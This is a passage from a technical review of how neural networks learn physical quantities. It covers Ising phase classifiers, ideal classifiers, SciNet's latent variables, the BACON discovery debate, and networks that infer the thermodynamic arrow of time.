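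The method also revealed a phase that had no label of its own. Dawid and colleagues labelled states along a line crossing three phases as either "liquid" or "not liquid", and the influence values split the "not liquid" examples into two groups. No such split appeared when they instead grouped the liquid with the middle phase. The most helpful examples lay deep inside the phases, which the researchers took as a sign that this network had not learned the order parameter properly.

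Influence values show which states a network treats as similar, but they don't give a formula. Any quantity that is flat in the liquid and grows in the wave phase would produce much the same pattern. Influence values also mix similarity with rarity, because unusual examples near the transition have more effect on the weights. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), a follow-up by the same team, reports a different pattern from the earlier paper for test states deep in the wave phase. According to *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (2021), influence values are comparable only for one test point within one model.

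### The output of an ideal classifier

Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors for the detection of phase transitions*, worked out what the best possible phase classifier would output. For the Ising magnet, this classifier does not use the order parameter, although all the studies above assume that an order parameter is a good thing for a classifier to learn.

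The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose a particular grid $x$ appears $n_1$ times in the training data with the label "cold" and $n_2$ times with the label "hot". If the classifier gives it a probability $y$ of being cold, its contribution to the loss is

$$-n_1 \ln y - n_2 \ln(1-y).$$

The derivative is zero when $n_1/y = n_2/(1-y)$, so the best output is $y = n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. With equal amounts of cold and hot data, and enough of both, the counts become proportional to probabilities:

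$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{cold}}(x)}{P_{\text{cold}}(x) + P_{\text{hot}}(x)}.$$

The best possible classifier's output depends only on how often each grid occurs in the two classes, not on any weights or layers. Its average output at another temperature is the sum, over all grids, of each grid's output times that grid's probability at that temperature.

A two-by-two grid of spins with open edges is small enough to work through by hand, since it has 16 arrangements and only three possible energies. In this example, the cold class comes from $T = 1$ and the hot class from $T = 4$, with $J = 1$.

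| Energy | Number of grids | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=4$ | Ideal "cold" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (all spins agree) | 2 | 0.901 | 0.299 | 0.751 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.099 | 0.660 | 0.130 |
| +4 (checkerboard) | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

At $T = 2$ the three probabilities are 0.546, 0.444 and 0.010, so the average output is $0.546 \times 0.751 + 0.444 \times 0.130 + 0.010 \times 0.007 \approx 0.47$. The average output is 0.69 at $T = 1$ and 0.31 at $T = 4$. It falls smoothly as the temperature rises, as a trained network's would, even though this calculation involves no training.

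The middle row contains eight grids with one odd spin, which have a magnetisation of 1/2, and four grids with two up and two down, which have a magnetisation of zero. The ideal classifier gives them all the same output. This holds for Ising grids of any size, because a grid's probability at a given temperature depends only on its energy. Substituting $e^{-E/T}/Z$ for the probabilities, where $Z$ is the constant that makes them add up to 1, gives

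$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\ln\frac{Z_{\text{hot}}}{Z_{\text{cold}}} - \left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{cold}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{hot}}}\right)E\right).$$

The ideal classifier is therefore an invertible function of the energy, and classifying by magnetisation is usually a very good approximation to it. This also makes sense of why Suchsland and Wessel found that their convolutional network's accuracy followed the energy rule even on data without domain walls.

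### When the better classifier misses the transition

Arnold and Schäfer evaluated the ideal output for Ising grids of 60 by 60 spins, using training data only from the two ends of the temperature range 0.05 to 10. This output gave the wrong transition temperature, and larger grids did not help.

The extreme case, where the cold class comes from zero temperature, shows why. Every cold example is perfectly uniform, so the ideal output is zero for any grid with a stray spin, and the average output depends only on how often uniform grids occur. On this grid, the expected number of stray spins at low temperatures is about $3600\,e^{-8/T}$, which reaches 1 at $T \approx 0.98$. Uniform grids therefore become rare at less than half the critical temperature. On a grid ten times as wide, the expected number reaches 1 at $T \approx 0.63$.

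Less extreme training data gives a smaller error. If the cold examples come from temperatures up to 1 and the hot ones from 4 upwards, Onsager's solution implies that on a very large grid the ideal classifier's output switches at about 2.11, 7% below the true value of 2.269. Alamino's single neuron, also trained only on temperatures outside this gap, gave 2.260. It came closer because it could only threshold the magnetisation, which drops to zero at the true transition temperature.

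Arnold and Schäfer found the same effect in trained networks. Small networks, early stopping and strong penalties on large weights all gave roughly the correct Ising transition temperature. Removing these restrictions made the networks better at their assigned task, bringing their outputs closer to the ideal ones, but this made the temperature estimate worse. They point out that this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, since the gap between training and test loss vanishes with enough data.

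Restricting the network does not always help, however. In Ising gauge theory, spins sit on the links of a lattice, and in the lowest-energy states the four spins around every square multiply to +1. No single spin or pair of spins reveals this order. On a finite lattice, squares that break this rule first appear at a fairly definite temperature, where the lowest-energy states become rare. The ideal classifier finds that temperature, but a restricted one does not.

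For the XY model, the ideal classifier again misses the transition, and Arnold and Schäfer confirm that detecting vortices is not the optimal strategy. Even the ideal version of the confusion test peaks at the wrong temperature, near $T = 1$, close to the peak in the heat capacity. Beach and colleagues got a peak in the same place with vortices as input, so their networks may have been doing the test well.

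A network can therefore "discover" a transition without learning the order parameter. An output that switches at some temperature shows that the data changes there, but a table of energies could produce the same switch. If a network has learned the order parameter, that is partly because of its size, architecture and training, since the loss alone would favour the energy.

Networks are still needed despite the formula. A grid of 60 by 60 spins has $2^{3600}$ arrangements, so in practice no snapshot repeats, and raw counts can't be used to classify a new one. Arnold and Schäfer avoided this problem by using the energy as the input, which requires knowing how to calculate it. For an unfamiliar system, how a network classifies new snapshots depends on which ones it treats as similar.

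### Filters that correspond to spin products

If a network's architecture influences which quantity it learns, researchers can choose an architecture that makes the quantity easy to read. Cybiński and colleagues did this with the branching network described earlier, which they call TetrisCNN because its filters have different shapes, like the pieces in the game. As in Wetzel and Scherzer's networks, a branch that covers two neighbouring spins can add only their product to what a single-spin branch computes. Physicists call the average of such a product a *spin correlator*.

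The network was trained to predict the strength of the magnetic field applied to a quantum Ising chain. Once training had switched off most branches, symbolic regression could also find a formula for the whole network. For spins measured along the direction in which they order, the formula for its prediction was $|2.798\,m - 1.013|$, where $m$ is the signed magnetisation ($R^2 = 0.97$). These fits use averages over all snapshots at a given field strength, so they describe the network's typical output better than its response to a single snapshot.

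They also tested TetrisCNN on Ising gauge theory, where it had to predict the inverse temperature. The surviving branch covered a two-by-two patch of sites and computed a product of four spins. Earlier work had shown only that the relevant quantity lay within a three-by-three patch, which left more than 250,000 possibilities. The energy in Ising gauge theory is built from this four-spin product. Arnold and Schäfer's argument implies this result, since the ideal estimate of temperature depends only on energy.

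The result for the chain is less clear-cut, because the researcher sets how heavily to penalise complicated shapes. With equal penalties for all shapes, the dominant branch in the same magnetisation experiment covered three spins. As the penalties became more unequal, it changed to two spins and then to one, with only a slight loss of accuracy. All the networks trained with the most unequal penalties used the magnetisation, but partly because Cybiński and colleagues had given it the lowest penalty. The gauge theory result depended much less on this setting.

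### Transformers and delayed generalisation

Two studies from 2025 applied newer ideas to the Ising magnet. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish *mechanistic* interpretation, which explains how a network's internal operations produce its answer, from *functional* interpretation, which describes the function from input to output. Neither study gives a complete interpretation of either kind.

Özönder (2025), in *Attention to Order*, used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. He trained a separate one for each of 29 temperatures, on 100 grids of 80 by 80 spins. Each network had to fill in the 6% of spins he had hidden. After five passes through the data, the loss was low for cold grids and jumped between temperatures of 2.2 and 2.3. The networks' attention weights, which control how much each position draws on every other, also became more evenly spread around 2.1 to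 2.2.

Training did not use the temperature labels, so the jump is not circular in the way Carrasquilla and Melko's square-lattice estimate was. But Özönder did not test what the transformers computed, and the losses suggest that it was simple. A network that used only the direction in which most spins point would have a loss of about 0.06 at $T = 1.6$ and 0.34 at $T = 2.2$, then 0.69 everywhere above the transition. Özönder reports uniformly high losses above 2.2. A network that had learned how neighbouring spins interact would do better, because even at $T = 3$, a spin whose four neighbours all point up has a 0.94 probability of pointing up. The transformers may therefore have learned little more than the magnetisation, which one attention layer can compute by averaging. Flipping spins around a hidden site while keeping the grid's average fixed would test this.

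Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, studied *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new examples. They trained a network with four hidden layers to sort 8 by 8 grids into four energy bands. It classified the training grids perfectly early on, but its accuracy on new grids stayed at about 55% until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to about 83% by roughly 17,000. Many weights shrank almost to zero during this rise, especially in the deeper layers, and the activations formed clusters that matched the energy bands.

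The "phase transition" in this paper is a change in the network during training and is unrelated to the magnet's critical temperature. The shrinking weights are a start on a mechanistic account, but they do not show how the network estimates energy. The clusters add little evidence, because any network that sorts grids into four bands has to separate them somewhere. An accuracy of 83% means that the network had not learned to calculate the energy exactly. Hutchison and Yevick did not report fitting a linear probe to each hidden layer throughout training. Because a linear probe cannot recover the energy from raw spins, this test would show whether the network begins to encode energy when its accuracy rises.

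## Latent variables and conserved quantities, 2018 to 2021

Researchers had to analyze a phase classifier after training to find out what it had learned. From 2018, some of them instead built networks with a bottleneck, so that the network would encode what it learned about a system in a few latent variables. Their data came mostly from moving systems, such as pendulums and planets, and they looked for physical parameters and conserved quantities.

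The best-known of these networks is SciNet, which physicists at ETH Zürich described in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020). They modelled it on a simplified picture of how a physicist works. A physicist who watches a particle move at constant speed can reduce the observations to two numbers, the starting position and the speed, which are enough to predict the particle's position at any later time.

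SciNet has two parts. An *encoder* turns an observation $o$ into latent variables $r$, and a *decoder* turns the latent variables and a question $q$ into an answer $a$:

$$r = E(o), \qquad a = D(r, q).$$

Training adjusts both parts together. An autoencoder must keep enough information to reconstruct its whole input, but SciNet needs only what the questions require.

For each latent variable, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and during training the decoder receives a random number drawn from the bell curve they define. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is

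$$\|\hat{a} - a\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right),$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the network's answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is smallest when $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ for every observation, which makes the variable pure noise. Storing information therefore has a cost, and training tends to empty any variable that does little to improve the answers. The term also discourages correlations between the variables.

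### Four simulated experiments

Iten and colleagues tested SciNet on four systems, all simulated.

| System | Observation | Question | Latent variables | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 50 positions over 5 seconds | Position at a chosen time, up to 10 seconds | 3 | Under 2% of the amplitude |
| Collision of two particles | 5 noisy positions of each particle before the collision | Later position of one particle, given 5 positions of the other | 1 | Under 4% of the orbit's radius |
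| One or two qubits | Probabilities for 10 or 30 fixed measurements | Probability for another measurement | 0 to 5, or 0 to 9 | Falls until there are 2 or 6 variables |
| Sun and Mars | Their directions as seen from Earth | Their directions over the following weeks, up to 50 | 2 | Under 0.4% of a full circle |

For the pendulum, only the spring constant $\kappa$ and the damping $b$ varied, and each latent variable was plotted against both. One variable changed almost linearly with the damping and hardly at all with the spring constant, and another did the reverse. The third stayed nearly constant, so the network had left the spare variable unused.

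Iten and colleagues describe the second variable sometimes as the spring constant and sometimes as the frequency. Their plot cannot distinguish the two, because they are almost linearly related over the range of spring constants used, from 5 to 10. With a mass of 1, the frequency is $\sqrt{\kappa - b^2/4}$, and over that range this curve deviates from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise.

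In the collision, a free particle hits a mass that turns on a rod. Both masses and the rod's length are 1, so the total angular momentum is $J = \omega - v$, where $\omega$ is the rod's angular speed and $v$ is the free particle's velocity in the $x$ direction. If $\omega = 2$ and $v = -1$, then $J = 3$. If the free particle leaves with $v' = 0.5$, the rod must turn at $\omega' = J + v' = 3.5$ because angular momentum is conserved.

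Iten and colleagues plotted the single latent variable against the angular momentum $J$ and concluded that the network stored $J$. The set-up makes this almost inevitable. The final velocity varies freely between examples, so $J$ is the only information the decoder needs about the motion before the collision. A network that makes accurate predictions through one latent variable has to store $J$ or an invertible function of it.

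Unlike a linear probe, the bottleneck shows whether the network uses the quantity. The decoder receives nothing else from before the collision, so replacing the latent value with one from another collision is the same as giving the network that other collision as input. Liao and Cao's pendulum network had no such restriction, and it encoded energy without using it.

A *qubit* is a quantum system with two basic states. In quantum theory, describing a pure state takes two real numbers for one qubit and six for a pair. Iten and colleagues checked only the number of latent variables in this case. They trained networks with more and more variables, and the error fell until there were two for one qubit and six for a pair. When the measurements were too limited to determine the state, the error stayed high however many variables the networks had.

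Adding a third latent variable still lowered the single-qubit error slightly. A qubit's possible states form the surface of a sphere, and two numbers that locate a point on that surface, such as latitude and longitude, must jump somewhere. Longitude jumps from 360° back to 0°. A continuous network can only approximate that jump with a very steep slope, which also makes its latent variables hard to interpret.

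### The Sun and Mars

The planetary data consisted of 3,665 weekly directions covering Copernicus's lifetime, from a simulation in which Earth and Mars move on circles at constant speed. This version of SciNet encodes the first pair of directions and then updates the latent variables once a week by the rule

$$r(t_{i+1}) = r(t_i) + c,$$

where training sets the constants in $c$. After each step, the decoder converts the latent variables back into directions as seen from Earth.

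Mars sometimes appears to reverse course when viewed from Earth, but viewed from the Sun, it advances by a steady 3.7° a week and Earth by 6.9°. Iten and colleagues plotted the network's two latent variables against the two planets' angles around the Sun and found that each variable was a linear combination of both angles. The update rule doesn't require the network to separate the two angles, because sums and differences of steadily changing angles also change steadily.

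In a commentary, Krenn, in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, wrote that SciNet had switched to a heliocentric worldview "without explicitly being told to do so". The latent variables are weaker evidence for Copernicus than this suggests. If $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$ are the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, the line from Earth to Mars is

$$\mathbf{d} = R_M(\cos\phi_M, \sin\phi_M) - R_E(\cos\phi_E, \sin\phi_E),$$

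where $R_M$ and $R_E$ are the radii of the orbits. This is the sum of two arms that turn at constant speeds. Copernicus read the arms as the orbits of two planets. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, in its simplest form, has the same two arms: Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves on a large circle around Earth. So the latent variables identify the two steady rotations but leave open which body is at rest.

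The input also practically contained one of the two angles, because Earth's direction from the Sun is opposite to the Sun's direction from Earth. The network only had to work out the angle of Mars.

### Matching pairs of observations

SciNet learns by answering questions about a system. In *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (2020), Wetzel and another group of co-authors used a simpler task, in which the network judges whether two observations belong to the same system. A *Siamese network* contains two copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy reduces its observation to a single number, $f(x)$, and a final stage compares the two numbers:

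$$\text{output} = g\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big).$$

Their first example was special relativity. Observers in relative motion assign different times and positions to the same event, but they agree on its *spacetime interval*, $t^2 - x^2 - y^2 - z^2$ (in units where the speed of light is 1). An event at $t = 5$, $x = 3$ has an interval of 16. An observer moving at 0.6 times the speed of light places it at $t = 4$, $x = 0$, which also gives 16. A different event, at $t = 5$, $x = 4$, has an interval of 9.

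$f$ must give the first two descriptions the same value and the third a different one for the network to match the first two and reject the third. A network that did this for every pair would have to compute an invertible function of the interval. Wetzel's team fitted a polynomial in the coordinates to the bottleneck neuron's value and recovered the interval. A clean quadratic fit also requires the invertible function to be close to linear over the range of the data, which the task does not guarantee.

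Wetzel's team used the same method on particles moving around a centre of force, where the network classified pairs of observations by whether they came from the same trajectory. The fit recovered the angular momentum, which for unit mass is $x v_y - y v_x$ and so is also quadratic. The energy is harder to fit with a polynomial because, for an attraction like gravity, it has the form $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - k/r$, and no polynomial in the coordinates equals $1/r$. The team also studied electric and magnetic fields, which change with the observer's motion, although certain combinations of them do not.

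A single neuron can't represent two conserved quantities separately, and an orbit has at least two. Wetzel and colleagues describe later methods that use loss functions designed to find several independent conserved quantities. Another later method creates its non-matching examples by deforming real trajectories.

*Improving Simulations with Symmetry Control Neural Networks* (2021) builds the link between symmetry and conservation into a neural network. In mechanics, if a system's energy does not depend on one of its coordinates, the momentum paired with that coordinate stays constant. The network transforms positions and momenta into new coordinates and is constrained so that the energy does not depend on some of them. For simple systems, formulas fitted to the network's latent variables gave conserved quantities such as momentum and angular momentum.

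### How much the designers supplied

One could object that in all of this work the researchers had already built much of the answer into the set-up. The objection is stronger in some cases than in others.

The bottleneck's width matters most in the collision example. Iten and colleagues gave the network one latent variable, exactly enough for the one relevant quantity, and set $\beta$ to zero, so only the width limited the representation. For the pendulum, they allowed one more variable than necessary, and the trained network left it unused. For the qubits, they tried a range of widths, so the count of two or six variables came from the experiments.

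The choice of training data also contains information. SciNet separated the pendulum's damping from its spring constant because the simulation varied them independently. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that separating quantities that are correlated in the training data would require some further criterion. In the Siamese experiments, the labels encode the symmetry, since a pair is labelled "same" when a change of observer turns one member into the other. An experimenter who didn't know relativity could collect such pairs by having two observers record the same event, but would still have to know that it was the same event.

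The result for the planets depends mostly on the assumption of uniform evolution, which fits the simulation perfectly because the simulated planets move uniformly. The real Mars has an elliptical orbit, and its angle as seen from the Sun runs up to about 10.7° ahead of or behind a steady rotation. With real observations, a network restricted to uniform evolution could still predict well by storing a fictitious steady angle and correcting it in the decoder, but its latent variables would then no longer be linear in the true angles.

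### The dispute over BACON

Researchers had a similar argument about BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon developed between 1978 and 1990. BACON used a few simple rules, not a neural network, to search tables of numbers for formulas. One formula it found was Kepler's third law, by which the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of its period.

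The first version received the two left-hand columns of this table.

| Distance $D$ | Period $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

If two columns increase together, the program tries their ratio, and if one increases while the other decreases, it tries their product. $D$ and $P$ both increase, so it computes $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies $D/P$ by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. $D^2/P$ rises while $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies them and finds that their product, $D^3/P^2$, is constant.

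Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that BACON's creators admitted to contriving these numbers to fit the law exactly. A later version used realistic values for six planets, giving each planet's distance from the Sun and the degrees it travels per day. Both quantities are already Sun-centred, so BACON began with the kind of variable that SciNet had to construct.

Heeffer's other example is the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface. One version of BACON received the sines themselves. The historical data would have led it elsewhere. Ptolemy's table for light passing from air into water fits a quadratic perfectly:

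$$r = 0.825\,i - 0.0025\,i^2,$$

where $i$ and $r$ are the angles of incidence and refraction in degrees. For an incidence of 80°, for example, it gives his value of 50°. Heeffer's explanation is that ancient astronomers built tables from steadily shrinking increments, so the numbers already contained a mathematical model. A program that simply looked for the best formula would have rediscovered that model instead of the law.

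Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued more generally, in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, that much research in artificial intelligence starts from hand-coded representations and so skips the process of making sense of complex data. One of their examples was BACON, which received only the two relevant columns of data, whereas Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could supply the representation ready-made, because they thought perception could not be separated from the rest of cognition.

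In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using search rules similar to BACON's. This gives some support to BACON as a model of how people search for a formula. It does not answer the objection from Chalmers and colleagues, because the participants received the same two columns of data as BACON.

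SciNet partly answers the criticism, because its encoder builds the variables from the observations. But someone still chose the observations, and the rule for how the latent variables evolve helped determine which variables SciNet found, much as BACON's columns had determined which variables it used. Heeffer later drew on BACON's limitations to temper expectations of neural networks in *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*.

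### The reply, and a network with a freer rule

Iten and colleagues acknowledge that SciNet relies on assumptions. They write that what makes a good representation is "a choice we have to make" and not a property of the physical system, but they claim that their choices are general. They ask for few variables, independent variables, or variables that change by a simple rule, and the encoder can learn any representation within those limits.

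They also prove that, if the decoder is smooth, the network needs at least as many latent variables as there are independent quantities needed to answer the questions. Without smoothness, a single latent variable could encode all of these quantities, just as the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 can be interleaved as 0.1324 and separated again. The theorem gives researchers a reason to find the number of latent variables by experiment, as they did for the qubits.

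They concede that many systems may have no representation that evolves uniformly, and suggest trying rules in order of increasing complexity until the predictions become accurate. For their simulated planets, this search would have stopped at the first rule, so the restriction to uniform evolution is less arbitrary than it looks. They did not show what the search would produce on a harder system.

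They argue that experiments could supply the same observations as their simulations, since the theories behind the simulations are well tested. A network could in principle find a different formulation of a theory that makes the same predictions, but in their four examples they looked for agreement with the textbook quantities.

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, dropped the assumption of uniform evolution. They kept the encoder and decoder but let the latent variables $h$ follow a differential equation,

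$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h),$$

in which $f$ is itself a small neural network. They used the same planetary set-up as SciNet and tried one to four latent variables. The loss was much lower with two than with one and only slightly lower with three or four, so they chose two. Both variables were again linear combinations of the angles seen from the Sun, and $f$ came out as two approximately constant speeds. The average relative error in those speeds was about 0.1, the largest among the paper's four examples.

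The network's use of steadily changing angles is better evidence than SciNet's result, because the network had a real alternative. Earth's orbit lies inside that of Mars, so the directions of the Sun and Mars from Earth together determine where both planets are. Those two directions therefore obey a differential equation of their own, and the network could have kept them as its latent variables. The loss did not penalise complicated equations. Training may have favoured the steady angles because a small network can represent a constant speed more easily than Mars's reversals of direction. However, the orbits were still circular, so a solution with constant speeds was available.

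In another example, an object moves under gravity and its distance $r$ from the central body changes unevenly. The input was the starting distance. Li and colleagues found that the two latent variables were linear combinations of $r$ and its rate of change. This check is looser than the one for the planets. Li and colleagues started every trajectory with the same velocity in their units, so at any given moment the examples lie along a curve, which a linear formula can fit more easily than a full grid of points.

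To separate $r$ from its rate of change, the researchers had to reintroduce an assumption by requiring the second latent variable to be the rate of change of the first. This is reasonable because most equations in physics are of second order. The two variables then matched $r$ and $dr/dt$ individually, apart from scale and offset. The same assumption separated a quantum wave function from its slope. It failed for a particle with spin, where the four latent variables remained mixtures of the four textbook quantities.

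## The thermodynamic arrow of time, 2019 to 2026

A film of ink spreading through water looks wrong in reverse, while a film of planets circling the Sun shows a possible motion in either direction. Physicists trace the difference to the second law of thermodynamics. For a very small system that law holds only on average, so the direction of a short film can be inherently ambiguous. In *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019) trained networks to guess the direction of such films. Theory gives the exact probability that each film runs forward, which makes this an unusually strict test against a known answer.

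### The guessing game

In a small system, an experimenter controls one parameter $\lambda$, such as the strength of a magnetic field. In the forward process, the system starts in equilibrium at $\lambda = A$ and the experimenter moves $\lambda$ to $B$ on a fixed schedule. In the reverse process, the system starts in equilibrium at $\lambda = B$ and the experimenter runs the schedule in reverse. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose which process to film, and plays the film backward if it shows the reverse process. A viewer therefore always sees $\lambda$ go from $A$ to $B$ and must guess which process was filmed.

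The best guess is determined by the work $W$ that the change in $\lambda$ does on the system during the film and the change in free energy, $\Delta F$, which is the least average work that could take the system from equilibrium at $A$ to equilibrium at $B$. Their difference, $W - \Delta F$, is the *dissipated work*. The second law requires its average over many forward runs to be zero or more, but it can be negative in a single run.

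In the late 1990s, Gavin Crooks derived a relation between the probabilities of a film under the two processes:

$$\frac{P_{\text{forward}}(\text{film})}{P_{\text{backward}}(\text{film})} = e^{\beta(W - \Delta F)},$$

where $\beta = 1/kT$, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. To see why, divide the film into small steps. In each step, $\lambda$ changes while the system stays put, which does work, and then the system makes a random move while $\lambda$ stays put, which exchanges heat with the surroundings.

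At a fixed $\lambda$, a move that raises the energy by $q$ is $e^{-\beta q}$ times as likely as the opposite move. Over the whole film, these factors multiply to $e^{-\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total heat absorbed. The two starting states contribute a factor of $e^{\beta(\Delta E - \Delta F)}$, where $\Delta E$ is the total change in energy. Since $\Delta E = W + Q$, the heat cancels, and the product is $e^{\beta(W - \Delta F)}$.

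With a fair coin, the probability that a film shows the forward process is its forward probability divided by the sum of the two. Dividing top and bottom by the forward probability gives

$$P(\text{forward} \mid \text{film}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(W - \Delta F)}}.$$

A single spin is enough to check this. Let its energy be $-Bs$, set $kT = 1$, and let the field $B$ switch instantly from $+1$ to $-1$. In the forward process, the spin points up at the moment of the switch with probability $e/(e + e^{-1}) \approx 0.88$. If it does, switching the field takes 2 units of work. In the reverse process, the field starts at $-1$, so the spin points up with probability 0.12. A player who sees an up spin should guess "forward" with a confidence of $0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88$. The formula gives the same number, since $\Delta F = 0$ and $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$.

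The best strategy is to guess "forward" whenever $W$ exceeds $\Delta F$ and ignore every other detail of the film. This is the same kind of ideal classifier as Arnold and Schäfer's, except that it uses dissipated work instead of the Ising magnet's energy.

### A particle in a moving trap

The simplest of the simulated systems is a particle that jitters in a fluid while a spring-like trap drags it along. Its energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa(x - \lambda)^2$, where $x$ is the particle's position, $\lambda$ is the centre of the trap and $\kappa$ is the trap's stiffness. Moving the trap forward by a small distance $\delta$ takes work of

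$$\kappa\,\delta\left(\lambda - x + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right).$$

The work is positive when the particle lags behind the trap and negative when it is far enough ahead. The particle usually lags in forward films and leads in backward films.

The trap has the same shape everywhere, so $\Delta F = 0$. The work in forward films follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the work in backward films follows its mirror image, with mean $-\mu$. The ratio of the forward curve's height to the backward curve's at $W$ is $e^{2\mu W/\sigma^2}$. Crooks's relation requires this ratio to equal $e^{\beta W}$, so when work is measured in units of $kT$, the variance must be twice the mean $\mu$.

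The best possible accuracy is therefore the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\mu}$ is positive. For a mean dissipated work of 2 $kT$, the mean is one standard deviation above zero and the accuracy is about 84%. It would be 59% for a mean of 0.1 $kT$ and 98.7% for 10 $kT$. Seif and colleagues report a theoretical optimum of 84% for their particle, and their network reached it.

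That network was *logistic regression*, the single sigmoid neuron from the magnet example, with the positions in the film as its inputs. The total work $W$ is a weighted sum of those positions plus a constant, and the exact likelihood is the sigmoid of $\beta W$. The network can therefore reproduce the theory exactly, with a weight of $-\beta\kappa\delta$ on every position except the last, whose weight is zero because the trap no longer moves. Seif and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the "seemingly remarkable" agreement.

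### Spin chains with a changing field or coupling

The other systems were rings of ten spins with energy

$$E = J\sum_i s_i s_{i+1} - B\sum_i s_i.$$

The first term has the opposite sign from the one used for the Ising grid above, so a positive $J$ favours neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions. In one experiment the field $B$ went from strongly positive to strongly negative, and in the other the coupling $J$ did. For each experiment, Seif and colleagues simulated 20,000 films at each of three temperatures, and used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

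When the field changes by $\delta B$, the work is $-\delta B \sum_i s_i$, which is again a weighted sum of the inputs. $\Delta F$ is zero because the initial and final fields are equal in strength and opposite in direction. One logistic regression could handle all three temperatures because the researchers divided the spins by the temperature before giving them to the network.

When the coupling changes by $\delta J$, the work is $\delta J \sum_i s_i s_{i+1}$. That sum contains products of neighbouring spins, which no weighted sum of single spins can reproduce. Seif and colleagues therefore also trained a convolutional network, whose filters process neighbouring spins together.

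| System | Network | Best possible accuracy | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle in a trap | Logistic regression | 84% | 84% |
| Chain, changing field | Logistic regression | 81%, 63%, 58% | 80%, 61%, 57% |
| Chain, changing coupling | Logistic regression | 89%, 60%, 56% | 67%, 50%, 50% |
| Chain, changing coupling | Convolutional | 89%, 60%, 56% | 89%, 59%, 54% |

Each cell lists three figures, ordered from the coldest chain to the hottest. The direction of time is harder to detect at higher temperatures, so even the best possible method is only slightly better than guessing on the hottest chains.

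Logistic regression failed on the changing coupling, as expected from the algebra, but it reached 67% at the lowest temperature, probably by using the weak constant field. At equilibrium, a cold ring whose spins tend to align will mostly line up with that field, with an average spin of about 0.76. The reverse process starts in that equilibrium, while the forward process only ends near it. The average spin can therefore differ between the two kinds of film, and a classifier can score well above chance without computing the work.

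Seif and colleagues also plotted the network's output probability for each test film alongside the exact likelihood curve. The points lay close to the curve wherever the network could compute the work. This comparison is a stricter test than accuracy, which depends only on whether the output is above or below 1/2.

The experiments test the $\Delta F$ part of the formula less severely. $\Delta F$ is zero for the particle and for the changing field. For the changing coupling, the exact solution of the ring gives about $-0.4\,kT$ at the lowest temperature and $-0.02\,kT$ at the next lowest. If the distribution of work is roughly bell-shaped, a network that ignored $\Delta F$ would lose less than a percentage point of accuracy.

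### Three ways of looking inside

Seif and colleagues first inspected the network with *inceptionism*, a technique from Google engineers that holds a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input until the network gives a chosen output. They started from a film that the network rated at about 0.5 and used gradient descent on the film to push the output towards 1 or 0. After each gradient step they rounded the spins back to up or down, and they allowed at most one spin to flip per time step.

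The resulting films agreed with the physics. In a real forward film of the changing-field experiment, the spins lag behind the field and turn over after it changes sign. In a backward film they turn over before the field changes sign, because reversing the film turns the lag into a lead. The method gives a readable picture of what the network treats as typical, but some of the picture's realism comes from the rounding and the limit on flips. The method also cannot separate the work from other quantities that depend on when the spins turn over.

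In the second inspection, the researchers replaced each film with two lists of numbers. One gave the sum of the spins, or magnetisation, in each window of ten time steps, and the other gave the sum of the products of neighbouring spins. They trained new logistic regressions on these lists and examined the weights. When the field changed, nearly all the weight was on the magnetisation, and when the coupling changed, it was on the neighbour products. In both cases the weights matched the theoretical values, and the results were similar across ten networks with different random starts.

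This is good evidence that these networks use the work, since a logistic regression has no other route from input to output. But it is verification in the sense of Wetzel and colleagues. The two summaries are the two sums in the energy formula, so training only had to select between quantities that the researchers already knew were relevant. These networks were also newly trained, and nobody identified the work in the filters of the earlier convolutional network, which had received the raw spins.

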